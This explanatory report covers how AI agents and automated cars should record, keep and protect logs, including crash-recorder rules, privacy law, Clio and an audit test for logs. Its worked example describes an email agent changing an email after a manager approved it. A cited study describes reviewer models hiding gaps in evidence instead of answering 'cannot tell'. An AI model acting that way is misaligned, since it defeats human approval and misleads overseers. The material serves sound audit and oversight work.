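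Researchers at Virginia Tech carried out a study, ordered by Congress, of how long event data recorders (EDRs) should record. In past crashes, five seconds of recording missed the start of the driver's steering in 80 per cent of rear-end crashes, 64 per cent of intersection crashes and 88 per cent of crashes in which the car left the road. The researchers then used recordings of everyday driving to measure how long drivers' actions before a crash lasted. To cover 90 per cent of cases, an EDR would need to record 6.0 seconds for a car drifting out of its lane, 12.3 seconds for a rear-end crash and 16.0 to 18.6 seconds for an intersection. Intersections are therefore the main reason for choosing 20 seconds.

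The higher sampling rate is meant to catch brief actions. If a driver mistakenly presses the accelerator to the floor for a quarter of a second, a record with two samples a second might miss it.

The extra samples take little memory. At one byte per sample, 190 extra samples for each of seven elements take 1,330 bytes. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2025) puts the whole record of one crash at 2.26 kB, up from 0.90 kB. General Motors estimated an increase from 720 to 8,260 bytes because it wanted to record all 46 of its pre-crash elements at the same rate. NHTSA replied that manufacturers could do so, but that the rule covered only seven elements.

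Memory also accounts for very little of the cost. In its 2022 proposal, NHTSA estimated $0.003 per vehicle for memory and treated other costs as negligible. After manufacturers objected, NHTSA produced the estimates below, in 2022 dollars.

| Cost per vehicle | EDR that needs only new software | EDR that needs new hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | $0.00 | $0.13 |
| Microcontroller | $0.00 | $1.10 |
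| Backup power | $0.00 | $0.02 |
| Redesign and validation | $0.87 | $0.87 |
| Assembly | $0.00 | $0.08 |
| Total | $0.87 | $2.20 |

NHTSA's estimate totals $13.3 million to $33.5 million a year, across about 15.2 million vehicles. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents manufacturers, estimated $231 million in the first year and $89 million a year after that. One reason for the difference is that NHTSA spread development costs over ten years of production, while the Alliance counted them all in the first year. The Alliance also estimated a higher cost per unit, $5.40.

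Manufacturers had reasonable concerns about the hardware needed for longer records. A crash can cut the car's main power, so the event data recorder (EDR) needs enough stored energy to finish writing, and it often shares that energy with the airbags. A larger capacitor might not fit in the existing housing. NHTSA's first analysis gave the capacitors' sizes in microfarads instead of millifarads, a 1,000-fold error, but the estimated cost of the upgrade is still $0.02 in the corrected analysis.

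Critics also questioned the benefit. General Motors considered eight seconds more than sufficient. SAE argued that the study measured drivers' behaviour and did not show that longer records would help investigators find the causes of crashes. It also said that recording more of a driver's behaviour threatens privacy. SAE is partly right about causes, because the study shows how much a longer record would capture but not how often it would change a conclusion. NHTSA could not quantify the safety benefit either. But longer records would cost only a few dollars per car, so the benefit would not need to be large to justify them.

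The rule was due to apply to all new vehicles with EDRs from September 2027. In May 2026, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) postponed the start by a year and phased in the requirement. It will apply to 25 per cent of each manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles from 1 September 2028, 50 per cent from September 2029, 75 per cent from September 2030 and all of them from September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in several stages have until 2033.

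NHTSA estimates that the delay will save $35.5 million to $89.8 million. It also feared that under a strict deadline manufacturers might disable their cars' event data recorders, which US rules do not require, and that less crash data would be recorded as a result. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that the changes needed little new memory and mostly minor software work, and that full compliance would come more than a decade after the deadline Congress had set.

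At 15.2 million vehicles a year, the delay means about 38 million more vehicles will be built with the shorter record. It saves $1 to $2.40 per vehicle, and many of these vehicles will be on the road for years. This seems a poor trade unless many manufacturers would otherwise have switched off their EDRs. Much of the expense comes from changing finished designs, so it makes sense for designers of new recorders to include spare memory and backup power from the start.

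A longer record would still not help the cyclist in the running example, because the US trigger requires a change in speed of 8 kilometres per hour within 150 milliseconds, far more than hitting a cyclist causes. Commenters asked NHTSA to change the trigger, but the agency decided this was outside the scope of the rule.

### Choosing a retention period

The retention period needs to be long enough for someone to notice the harm, trace it to the system, complain, and get the operator to stop the deletion. The recipient of the email complained the next day, but the customer whose account number it disclosed might learn of the leak only when a fraudster used the number five months later. If that customer took another 30 days to trace the leak to the company, and the company took a week to find and protect the records, about 187 days would have passed since the email was sent. A system that deleted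 traces after 180 days would have deleted the trace of this email about a week earlier.

An operator can collect the delays between past incidents and the complaints about them, then choose a retention period that covers, say, 95 per cent of those delays. The US study chose a recording time in a similar way. This method can undercount late complaints, because staff may turn away those they can no longer investigate. To avoid this, the operator should record the date of every complaint, even when the trace is gone.

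Legal claims can arrive years after the harm, and the time limit depends on the country and the type of claim. Keeping every full trace that long would be expensive and often hard to justify under privacy law. Instead, the operator can suspend deletion of an incident's records as soon as someone reports the incident, which lawyers call a legal hold. A hold can't protect records of unreported harm, so the operator should keep the small permanent records at least until the time limit for claims has passed.

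### Minimum periods in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets minimum periods for keeping logs from high-risk systems, in Article 19 for providers and Article 26(6) for deployers. According to datenschutz notizen, a German data-protection blog, both must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions must keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. These duties will apply only when the Act's delayed rules for high-risk systems take effect.

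A retention period of 180 days would be slightly too short, because six months last between 181 and 184 days. More importantly, six months is a minimum, and a system whose harm usually takes a year to appear needs a longer period to suit its purpose.

The words "under its control" matter when several companies hold parts of a trace. If the email agent's model supplier deletes prompts after six months and the deployer keeps approvals for three years, an investigator in the second year can see who approved an email but not what the model received. The companies should agree on the same retention period in their contract, or the deployer should keep its own copy of the prompts.

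Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system reaches the market. That documentation includes the test logs, so providers must keep them about 20 times as long as the minimum for deployment logs. Storing the logs from the 3,000-run campaign for ten years costs $270, as calculated earlier.

### Deleting detail before summaries

An operator can keep different layers of the log for different lengths of time, deleting the bulky detail first and keeping the small records longest. The table shows one possible scheme for the email agent at a million runs a day. The 2.5 per cent matches the earlier example, where the operator kept 250 of 10,000 daily runs. The 5 KB for permanent records is an assumption.

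| Layer | Retention period | Stored volume | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full traces of all runs, additions only | 30 days | 12 TB | $224 |
| Full traces that a rule or random draw selected (2.5% of runs) | 2 years | 7.3 TB | $136 |
| Permanent records of all runs (5 KB each) | 5 years | 9.1 TB | $170 |
| Total | | 28.4 TB | $530 |

Keeping every full trace for 180 days would cost $1,340 a month and leave no records after that. The layered scheme costs less, and four years later its records still show who approved an email and where it went. But it would probably not help the customer who discovered the fraud after five months. The permanent records would identify the email but not what the agent had read before writing it, unless a rule or random draw had selected that run. An operator that expects such complaints should keep all the full traces for longer, and at these prices it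 can probably afford to. If the agent is a high-risk system, the events logged under Article 12 must be kept for at least six months, whichever layer they are in.

The car's camera images take up the most space, but if the operator deletes them first, nobody can check the car's list of detected objects. For a collision or a serious complaint, the operator should keep the images and the list together, and save space by deleting the images from uneventful trips.

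Before deleting a detailed trace, the operator must decide what to keep in any summary without knowing what a later investigator will ask. Copying fields such as recipients, times and approvals directly from the trace is safer than having a language model describe the run, because nobody can check the description once the trace is gone. For each deletion, the system should record the run's identifier, the date and the rule it applied, so that an auditor can distinguish routine deletion from the destruction of evidence.

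## Protecting people whose data the logs contain

A full trace of one run by the email agent might contain a customer's account number, a stranger's medical complaint and the exact second a manager clicked "approve". A driverless car's trace might show a child's face. Some of these people agreed to the recording, some had little choice, and many do not know about it.

| Whose data | In testing | In deployment |
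|---|---|---|
| Users | Staff or volunteers, who can ask questions and refuse | Customers, who may have accepted terms they never read |
| Passengers | Engineers and safety drivers | The person who booked the trip, and companions who agreed to nothing |
| Bystanders | Nobody in simulation, but pedestrians and cyclists in a road trial | Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers on every trip |
| People named in documents the agent reads | Invented people, unless developers copied real records | Customers, colleagues and strangers mentioned in emails |
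| Supervising staff | Safety drivers and testers | Managers who approve emails, and remote supervisors |

Developers can easily keep software tests from harming anyone's privacy by inventing the data. Copying the real customer database into the sandbox is quicker, but it exposes real people's secrets to the most detailed recording. If the system is high-risk under EU law, its provider may then have to keep those test logs for ten years. Invented records avoid this and also make leaks easier to find. If an account number belongs to no real customer, a tester who sees it in outgoing traffic knows that it came from the test. However, it takes work to make invented records realistic enough that the model does not detect the test.

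### Consent in real-world tests

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has its own consent rules for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions before they reach the market (Articles 60 and 61). Participants must give informed consent before they take part. The provider must explain the test's purpose and expected length, the right to refuse or leave without giving a reason, and how to ask for the system's output to be reversed or disregarded. It must also date and document the consent and give the participant a copy. Law enforcement is exempt where asking for consent would defeat the test, but the test must not harm the people involved, and the tester must delete their data afterwards.

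A participant who withdraws can demand immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data. This is fair to the participant but can distort the test results. Suppose 1,000 people each try a system once and it fails for 20 of them. If ten of those 20 withdraw in annoyance and their records are deleted, the log shows ten failures in 990 runs, and the recorded failure rate drops from 2% to about 1%. The tester can prevent this by keeping an anonymous tally of results.

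The Act treats consent to take part as separate from consent to data processing under privacy law, so a signed form for the trial does not determine how long the developer may keep the trace. The rules also protect only participants. When a volunteer lets the email agent read their inbox, it also reads messages from people who never agreed to the test. Road tests of driverless cars fall mostly under vehicle law instead, and testers cannot get consent from every passing cyclist. Testers can instead put signs on the car, provide a public contact address and delete uneventful footage early, though these measures protect people less than consent would.

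### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to most logs that contain information about an identifiable person. Several of its rules make complete logging harder.

Under purpose limitation, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and not use them later in ways incompatible with those purposes. A company that records how long managers spend on each approval, in order to check that oversight is real, cannot simply reuse the figures to decide who gets a bonus. Data minimisation restricts collection to what the purpose requires. A company can therefore use its list of audit questions to justify legally what it logs, but it will struggle to justify a field that isn't needed to answer any of them.

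It is hard to state a specific purpose for keeping full traces, because their main advantage is that they can reveal failures nobody foresaw. "Finding unexpected leaks during the first month after release" is a better purpose than "it may turn out to be useful", and it justifies keeping every trace for a month more easily than for five years.

Under the storage limitation principle, an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. After that, it can keep anonymous counts. Article 17 also gives people a right to have their data erased, for example when the organisation no longer needs the data or when they withdraw the consent on which the processing relied.

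A legal duty to log gives the organisation a lawful basis for making records, but only those the duty covers. Article 17 of the GDPR lets the organisation refuse to erase these records while the duty requires it to keep them. It can also refuse to erase data it needs to bring or defend a legal claim. But the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log relevant events, which is not obviously a duty to keep the full text of every email. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs also does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

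An ordinary email agent is usually not high-risk, so its operator will probably have to rely on "legitimate interests". This basis requires the operator to weigh its reasons for recording against the interests of the people recorded, who may object. Recording health information needs a further justification. Defending a legal claim is one, but it is much easier to apply to a single disputed email than to a large archive of emails nobody has disputed.

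People can also ask for a copy of their data, and these requests are expensive to answer if the operator cannot search its log. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that GDPR duties become harder to meet when a workflow spans several companies, because the companies have no shared way to assemble the evidence. A customer might ask the email agent's deployer to erase their data without knowing that a model supplier and an outside data service also hold copies.

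If a bystander, such as a cyclist, asks a car company to delete her image, the company may not know which footage shows her. Article 11 of the GDPR does not require it to collect extra information just to identify her, and building a face-recognition system to find her would defeat the purpose of protecting her privacy. She can supply a time and place, which is one reason for the company to keep footage searchable by both.

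### Crash records without names or dates

Regulators can leave out much of the information that could identify a driver, as they have in the rules for ordinary crash recorders. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), which covers event data recorders in cars and vans, excludes the vehicle identification number, other details of the vehicle, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. Its definition of event data also excludes sound and video. The data stay in the vehicle until someone retrieves them under national or regional law, or a later event overwrites them.

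The remaining data is mostly physical, such as speed, braking and the force of the impact, but it also includes some facts about people, such as whether a seat belt was fastened and an occupant's rough size class. Anyone who takes the recorder out of a known car can link the data to its owner. The exclusions therefore protect people most when copies of crash records are stored in a database, where a thief or a curious employee has the file but not the car.

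When a car's record omits the date and time, investigators cannot compare it directly with outside evidence such as a traffic light's log, a phone record or security camera footage. They also cannot prove from the file alone which car it came from or who was driving, so they have to document how they obtained it.

Two counters that the regulation defines can substitute for the missing date. They record how many times the car had been switched on since the recorder's first use, one as of the crash and the other as of the download. If the counts are 2,310 and 2,311, the record probably describes the latest crash, whereas a first count of 1,900 would mean it describes an older one. The counts help an investigator put events in order and reveal much less about the driver's life than a date would.

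A recorder for automated driving (DSSAD) has to provide evidence that ordinary crash recorders were not designed to capture. If the automated system handed control to a person two seconds before the car hit a cyclist, the order of those events may decide who is liable. Relative time would be enough to establish the order, but an investigator needs the actual time to compare the car's record with a remote supervisor's log or the driver's phone. The images, which UN Regulation No. 185 requires, show whether there was a cyclist whom the software failed to detect.

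The record also identifies people who have no connection with the car. Eight cameras taking ten images a second would produce 1,120 images in the 14 seconds around a trigger. Any of them might show a face, a number plate or a street sign that reveals the location.

Both choices are reasonable for their purposes. Leaving the time and images out of an automated car's recorder would protect passers-by, but it may leave an injured cyclist with no evidence. Adding them to every ordinary crash recorder would be harder to justify, because there is usually no dispute about whether a human was driving. An automated car's designer can still borrow from No. 160 by storing times relative to the trigger in the main record and keeping the actual time, location and vehicle identity in a separate file that fewer people can open.

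### Techniques and what they cost an auditor

An operator can protect data by never recording them, separating them from people's identities, keeping them only temporarily, or limiting who can read them. The table applies the main techniques to two questions an auditor might ask.

| Technique | Did the email disclose another customer's account number? | Was the cyclist visible to the car? |
|---|---|---|
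| Redaction at capture | Only if the placeholders distinguish one customer from another | Usually, if the software blurs faces but leaves bodies visible |
| Pseudonyms with a separate key | Yes, though the key holder may have to confirm who the customers are | Little effect, because a pseudonym does not hide a face |
| Storage on the device until a trigger | Only if something triggered a save before deletion | Only if something triggered a save before deletion |
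| Encryption with deletable keys | Yes, until someone deletes the key | Yes, until someone deletes the key |
| Restricted and recorded access | Yes, after approval | Yes, after approval |
| Aggregate summaries | No | No |

**Redaction at capture** removes personal details before the software writes the log entry. This gives strong protection because nobody can steal or demand a detail that was never stored, but the detail cannot be recovered later. If the software replaces every name with "[name]", an auditor cannot tell whether the agent sent Ms Khan her own account number or someone else's. Numbered placeholders such as "[customer 1]" and "[customer 2]" preserve that distinction without storing names. Blurring a cyclist's face in a car's images hides her identity, but it also hides whether she was looking towards the car.

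Redaction software also misses some personal details. If a million runs a day each mention three names and the software finds 99 per cent of them, 30,000 names a day still reach the log. Even if the software removed every name, a sentence such as "the only dentist in our village has been diagnosed with epilepsy" could still identify someone. An operator should therefore not assume that redacted text is anonymous, although it is less sensitive than the original.

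A **pseudonym** replaces an identity with a code, so that an auditor can follow one customer through many entries without knowing who the customer is. A plain hash of the person's phone number or email address is a weak pseudonym. A single graphics processor can compute a billion hashes a second, so an attacker could hash all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers in ten seconds and look for matches. The software should add a secret key to the hash, and someone outside the team that reads the logs should hold that key. When an incident requires a name, the key holder can identify that one person.

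When logs are pseudonymised, the auditor depends on whoever holds the key that links codes to people. The key holder may be slow or unavailable, or may have an interest in the outcome. Pseudonymous data also remain personal data for an organisation that can reverse the codes. Even without the key, a person's pattern of activity may identify them. Changing the codes every month reduces this risk, but the auditor then needs the key holder's help to connect a permission given in March with an email sent in April.

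**Storage on the device** avoids creating a central archive that staff can browse or attackers can copy. A car's ring buffer works this way if the car uploads nothing until a trigger or a complaint. However, the buffer may overwrite the relevant data before a complaint arrives, and the only copy is in a machine that the owner may sell, repair or scrap. The method suits cars better than email agents, which usually run on company servers.

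**Deletable keys** help operators erase personal data in tamper-evident logs, which are built to expose any deletion. The software encrypts each person's data with a separate key and stores the encrypted text in the log. To erase the data, the operator deletes the key and every backup of it. The encrypted text stays in the log, so integrity checks computed on it still pass, but nobody can read it.

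Deciding whose key to use is harder than encrypting the data. An email may contain data about the sender, the recipient and a customer neither has met. If each run has a single key, deleting it to erase the customer's data also destroys the record of who approved the email. Encrypting each field separately solves this for account numbers and addresses but not for a paragraph about several people. Operators should therefore store the approval, the time and the rule that applied outside the deletable part, using a pseudonym for the staff member if necessary.

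Restricting access preserves the most evidence. An investigator might have to give an incident number and get a second person's approval before opening a trace. The system would then record who opened it, when and why. This slows urgent work and discourages the open-ended reading that finds unfamiliar failures. It also protects people only if someone reviews the access records.

Tesla's experience shows why access to footage needs such controls. Drawing on interviews with nine former employees, Reuters (2023) reported in *Tesla workers shared sensitive images recorded by customer cars* that groups of employees had shared customers' recordings on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. The recordings included a naked man approaching a car and a crash in which a Tesla hit a child on a bicycle. Tesla had told customers that camera recordings stayed anonymous and were not linked to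 them or their vehicles, but seven former employees said their software could show where a recording was made.

Reuters could not obtain the shared images, so the evidence is testimony, and it could not establish how widespread the practice was. Still, several people described the same practice independently of any formal complaint, and it happened despite a promise of anonymity. Staff who label images to improve driving software need to see the road, but they rarely need to know the location, download the footage or have an easy way to send it to colleagues.

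### Clio and the limits of summaries

An operator can also let software read the conversations and show people only the patterns. Anthropic does this with Clio, a system for studying how people use its Claude models (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A model first writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. A model describes each remaining group, again leaving out private details, and another check removes any description that still contains them.

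To measure accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio reconstructed the categories with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. In a privacy audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private data. Anthropic ran both evaluations itself, and artificial conversations are probably easier to sort by topic than messy real ones.

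Summaries protect privacy but do not necessarily save money. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, analysing a million runs a day would cost about $14,600 a month, roughly 11 times the $1,340 calculated earlier for storing full traces of the same number of runs for 180 days. Agent runs may be longer than chats, which would raise the cost further.

Summaries also cannot establish what happened in a particular case. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. It could show that the email agent often handles billing disputes, but not whether a manager approved the email that leaked an account number. For safety investigations, where it needs to act against individuals, Anthropic removes Clio's minimum group sizes and final privacy check, and lets authorised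 staff link the results to accounts. So even Anthropic, which has most clearly demonstrated the value of summaries, still needs identifiable records for enforcement.

Anthropic later renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let outsiders use it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. The groups wrote the questions and received only the grouped results. This made mistakes hard to catch, because nobody could read the conversations behind a misleading category. The researchers practised on a public set of chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations.

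Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will name one, however minor. An auditor who asks a model "What did the agent do wrong?" about a million runs will therefore get a fault for every run. The question should allow the answer "nothing notable", and someone should check a sample of answers against the full traces before relying on the totals.

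Totals can also reveal information that the system hides. In the appendix's example, 70 per cent of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 per cent show medium. The system hides the high-frustration category because it is too small, but subtraction shows that it contains exactly one conversation. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy breach unless it leads to information about an identifiable person.

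Outside tests of the privacy protections have produced different results. Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's published data. They identified none, but linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that contained artificial medical chats and recovered the target's medical history in up to 65 per cent of cases.

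Anthropic considers such attacks possible but too difficult in practice to be worth the effort. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the protection then depends on the attack staying impractical rather than on a formal guarantee. Their experiment shows that the Imperial audit cannot settle the question, because that audit tested what an outsider could learn from data already published. The experiment did not show a leak from the live service. Operators should be cautious about publishing even grouped results from medical or legal conversations.

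### The OpenAI preservation order

A retention policy also cannot guarantee that data will serve only their original purpose, because a court can override it. The New York Times and other publishers, who are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced. In May 2025, a magistrate judge's order, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551* (Wang, 2025), required the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

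According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), this covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most business customers who connected their own software to its models. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or customers with a zero-retention agreement, whose prompts and answers OpenAI never stored.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) let OpenAI stop holding data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI had to keep the other data it had already preserved, and to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of named websites. A chat that someone in the United States deleted in June 2025 might therefore still have been stored.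 In October 2025, OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the preserved data and that it would not be handing it over at that time.

In a second dispute, the publishers asked for an entire sample of 20 million conversations from OpenAI's long-term storage. OpenAI (2025) objected that removing names, contact details and numbers would not make a conversation private if it still described someone's finances or immigration status. It proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. The publishers estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of ChatGPT conversations were particularly relevant to their claims, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

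The court rejected this proposal because the other conversations could bear on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards the magistrate judge relied on: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting use of the material. The district judge upheld her decision in January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026), and OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* confirms that the company complied. In March, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets, of 78 million and 10 million logs, and told the parties to discuss a suitable way to remove identifying details (order quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

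OpenAI had a commercial interest in limiting disclosure, but its point about private content is correct. The court also had good reason to look beyond the obvious matches, since a company should not be able to choose the evidence about its own conduct. The users whose conversations were in dispute had no part in the argument.

OpenAI compresses old conversations and leaves only a little information, such as the date, searchable, so it would have had to decompress billions of conversations to find every mention of The New York Times. The small search index recommended earlier for saving money would also let an operator offer a court, or a customer who wants their data erased, something more precise than a bulk sample. The court may still ask for the sample, as the order shows.

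### AI providers' retention terms

An agent's deployer usually sends prompts to a model supplier, so the supplier's terms determine whether a second copy of the trace exists. Under the terms OpenAI set out in 2025, it removed the inputs and outputs of business customers' software from its logs after 30 days. It also removed deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days, and administrators of Enterprise and Edu accounts chose how long to keep conversations that had not been deleted. All these periods had an exception for legal duties, so the preservation order could override them.

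Consumer services can keep data for much longer. In August 2025, Anthropic extended retention to five years for users who let it train models on their chats, and kept the 30-day period for those who did not. Google's terms for its Gemini app that year allowed it to keep human-reviewed conversations for up to three years, even if the user deleted their history. An employee who pastes a customer's email into a personal account may therefore create a copy that lasts far longer than the company's own log.

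Zero retention offers the strongest protection against later demands on the supplier. But it may cover only particular services, and a supplier could exclude a model it wants to monitor closely for misuse. A deployer should get written confirmation that zero retention covers the exact model and service, and check again before switching to a newer model.

Zero retention also leaves the deployer solely responsible for the evidence, because the deployer's copy of the prompts is then the only one. The deployer should protect that copy with the techniques above and expect that a court may ask for it.

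## Checking before release that the deployment log will suffice

Sampling, storage limits and privacy measures all remove information from the deployment log, and an operator may not learn which information it needed until after an incident. A developer can find out before release by using failures from testing, for which full records exist. The developer cuts these records down to what the deployed system would have kept, then asks people who have not seen the full records to investigate the failures.

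### The log-reduction test

1. Choose fully recorded test runs that include failures, near misses and some ordinary runs. Without the ordinary runs, reviewers would know that every log hides a problem.
2. Write down the correct answer to each audit question, using the full trace and any outside records, such as those of the test mail server.
3. Delete every field and event that the deployed system would not keep.
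4. Give the cut logs to one group of reviewers and the full logs to another. Reviewers may answer "cannot tell", and they must cite the entries behind every other answer.
5. Restore the fields whose loss caused wrong or missing answers, and repeat the test on new runs.

The deletion in step 3 has to follow the deployment rules for each run. If a run would have fired a trigger, the reviewers get the detail that the trigger would have saved. Otherwise they get only the permanent records, because a small random sample would probably have missed the run. The developer should also choose a date for the imagined complaint, because reviewers who could answer every question from the log the next day may be able to answer only a few five months later, when the full traces are gone.

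The group with full logs is needed because, as *CatchBench* (2026) points out, a thin record and a weak review method produce the same low score. If reviewers fail with the full log too, restoring fields will not help. The citations guard against lucky guesses and overconfidence. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three language models identify which evidence in agents' records rested on more than the agent's own words. The models overestimated the share of such evidence by 18 to 55 percentage points.

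*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proposes a similar test, with planted violations and a separate count of false accusations, but reports no results. In the closest published experiment, *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) generated 312 traces of agents updating records such as orders and support tickets. In 216 of them, one component chose a valid reference to the wrong record, and later steps faithfully updated that record. Five language models reviewed each trace in full and in several reduced versions.

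With the full trace, the models found the step where the fault began in 34 to 97 per cent of cases. With only the fields that generic monitoring standards capture, they still detected almost every failure but found its origin in at most 0.5 per cent of cases. Without the content of decisions, such as which reference a component chose, none of the five models found the origin in any case.

The experiment's design explains part of this result. Zhu and Pu built the faults in pairs that became identical without the decision content, so no reviewer could have scored above 50 per cent. But they found the same pattern in 218 traces of agent failures that nobody had planted. The models identified the decisive step in 10 to 24 per cent of these traces with the full content, and in none without it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduced those traces, reports a smaller drop in accuracy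 when reviewers saw each step's output but not its input or metadata. Accuracy fell from 62 to 51 per cent for naming the responsible agent and from 28 to 16 per cent for identifying the faulty step.

Four of the five models in Zhu and Pu's experiment did at least as well without tool inputs and state changes in the log, perhaps because the extra detail drew their attention to later events. A developer may therefore be able to leave some bulky fields out.

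Zhu and Pu also gave the models traces that fitted two different origins equally well, and instructed them to report when the evidence was insufficient. No model chose one origin over the other when the traces held little detail, but two models did so every time when the traces held more. Reviewers like these would hide the gaps that the log-reduction test is meant to find, so a developer who uses a model as a reviewer should first check that it can answer "cannot tell".

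### A worked example for the email agent

Suppose the developer chooses 40 runs from a test campaign: 25 failures, 7 near misses and 8 ordinary runs. The cut-down log contains the sent email, the time and result of each approval, and every blocked attempt. It omits the text the manager saw and everything the agent read. The counts are invented for illustration.

| Audit question | Full log | First cut | Restored log, 40 new runs |
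|---|---|---|---|
| Did a person approve the text that went out? | 40 right | 27 right, 9 wrong, 4 cannot tell | 40 right |
| Had a policy check blocked an earlier version? | 39 right, 1 wrong | 38 right, 2 wrong | 39 right, 1 wrong |
| Where did the personal data in the email come from? | 35 right, 3 wrong, 2 cannot tell | 6 right, 12 wrong, 22 cannot tell | 33 right, 4 wrong, 3 cannot tell |

In the nine runs where reviewers answered the approval question incorrectly, the agent had changed the email after the manager approved it. The cut log showed an approval followed by a sent email, and the reviewers assumed that the approved text was what the agent sent. These errors are worse than the four "cannot tell" answers, which would at least prompt an investigator to look for other evidence. The developer can prevent such errors by storing a 32-byte hash of the approved text, which a reviewer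 can compare with a hash of the sent email.

To answer the question about personal data, the developer restores an identifier for each document and database record that the agent read. At 40 bytes each, 25 identifiers add 1 KB to a run's permanent records. Keeping them for five years, at a million runs a day and the storage prices used earlier, costs about $34 a month. The identifiers help only while the documents exist, so the company must keep the documents too or accept that some questions can't be answered.

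The developer should restore the smallest promising field first. If reviewers still need the whole trace, a new trigger or a longer retention period may work better than another permanent field. The final check should use new runs, because a developer could otherwise fit the log to the 40 runs already examined and miss the next failure. Even with 40 right answers out of 40, the restored log could still fail in up to about 7.5 per cent of similar cases, by the statistical rule used earlier for clean test logs. The test also cannot show whether the log would suffice for kinds of failure that never occurred in testing.

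### What investigators can infer without ordinary logs

*Auditable Agents* (Nian and colleagues) examines whether an investigator could work out who did what if the logs were missing. It reports experiments from *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) on text that several agents wrote together. As each agent writes, its software uses the agent's own secret key to slightly change the probabilities of certain tokens. An auditor with all the keys later moves a window along the finished text, checks which key's pattern fits best, and marks a boundary wherever the best-fitting key changes.

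The researchers tested the method on groups of four to six agents arranged in a star around one coordinator, a chain or a tree. It assigned 82 to 87 per cent of tokens to the right agent. A statistical method that compared writing styles reached 73 to 77 per cent, while two language models that guessed from the text alone got less than a third right. The hidden signal's advantage over the statistical method is therefore much smaller than its advantage over the language models. The hidden-signal method also recovered the order in which agents followed one another, with a similarity score of 0.91 to 0.95 out of 1.

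In a harder experiment, researchers tried to identify which agent was responsible for a failed run from its transcript. With the agents' names removed, three methods of analysis found the responsible agent in 0 to 4 per cent of cases without the hidden signal and 22 to 24 per cent with it. An investigator who relied on the signal would therefore still be wrong about three times in four. Finding the exact step was harder, with 4 to 15 per cent accuracy.

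These signals could show which of two agents wrote the paragraph that disclosed an account number, even after someone had copied the email into another system. They could not show what the agent read, which tools it called or whether a manager approved the email. Heavy rewriting also weakens them, and they exist only if every agent's developer added them beforehand. Most developers who can do that can also keep a proper log, so the method is best used as a backup for text that leaves the system.

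### Testing the recorder

The log-reduction test assumes that the recorder saves everything it is supposed to. Developers need to check this assumption under the conditions that accompany real failures.

| Fault | How to test it | What should survive |
|---|---|---|
| Power loss | Cut the power at random moments, including during an action | An entry for every action with an outside effect |
| Network loss | Disconnect the recorder from central storage for a minute, then for a day | Every entry, in order and without duplicates |
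| Full storage | Fill the memory before a run | The permanent records, and an alert |
| Wrong clock | Shift one component's clock by several seconds | The true order of events, and a warning |
| Crash damage | Read the recorder after crash tests, and after cutting its cables | At least the seconds before the impact |

The tester needs a count of what happened that is independent of the log. *Mandato* (2026), which proposes a system for controlling agents' actions, describes a planned test that restarts the system's logging software and interrupts its services, then checks that every call that reached a tool has a log entry. Any missing entry counts as a defect, which is the right standard for actions such as sending an email.

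A power failure can erase log entries because software often holds them in temporary memory before writing them to permanent storage. The design in *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) buffers its audit log in this way. *Governed MCP* (2026) reports that adding an entry to its log takes 0.73 microseconds and forcing it into permanent storage takes about a millisecond, but its design leaves out the slower step. If the power failed before the entry was permanently stored, an email could go out with no record of it. The software can prevent this by permanently storing "about to send" before it sends the email and adding the result afterwards. An investigator who finds an entry without a result then knows to check the mail server. Permanent storage adds about a millisecond, which is short compared with the seconds an agent waits for its model.

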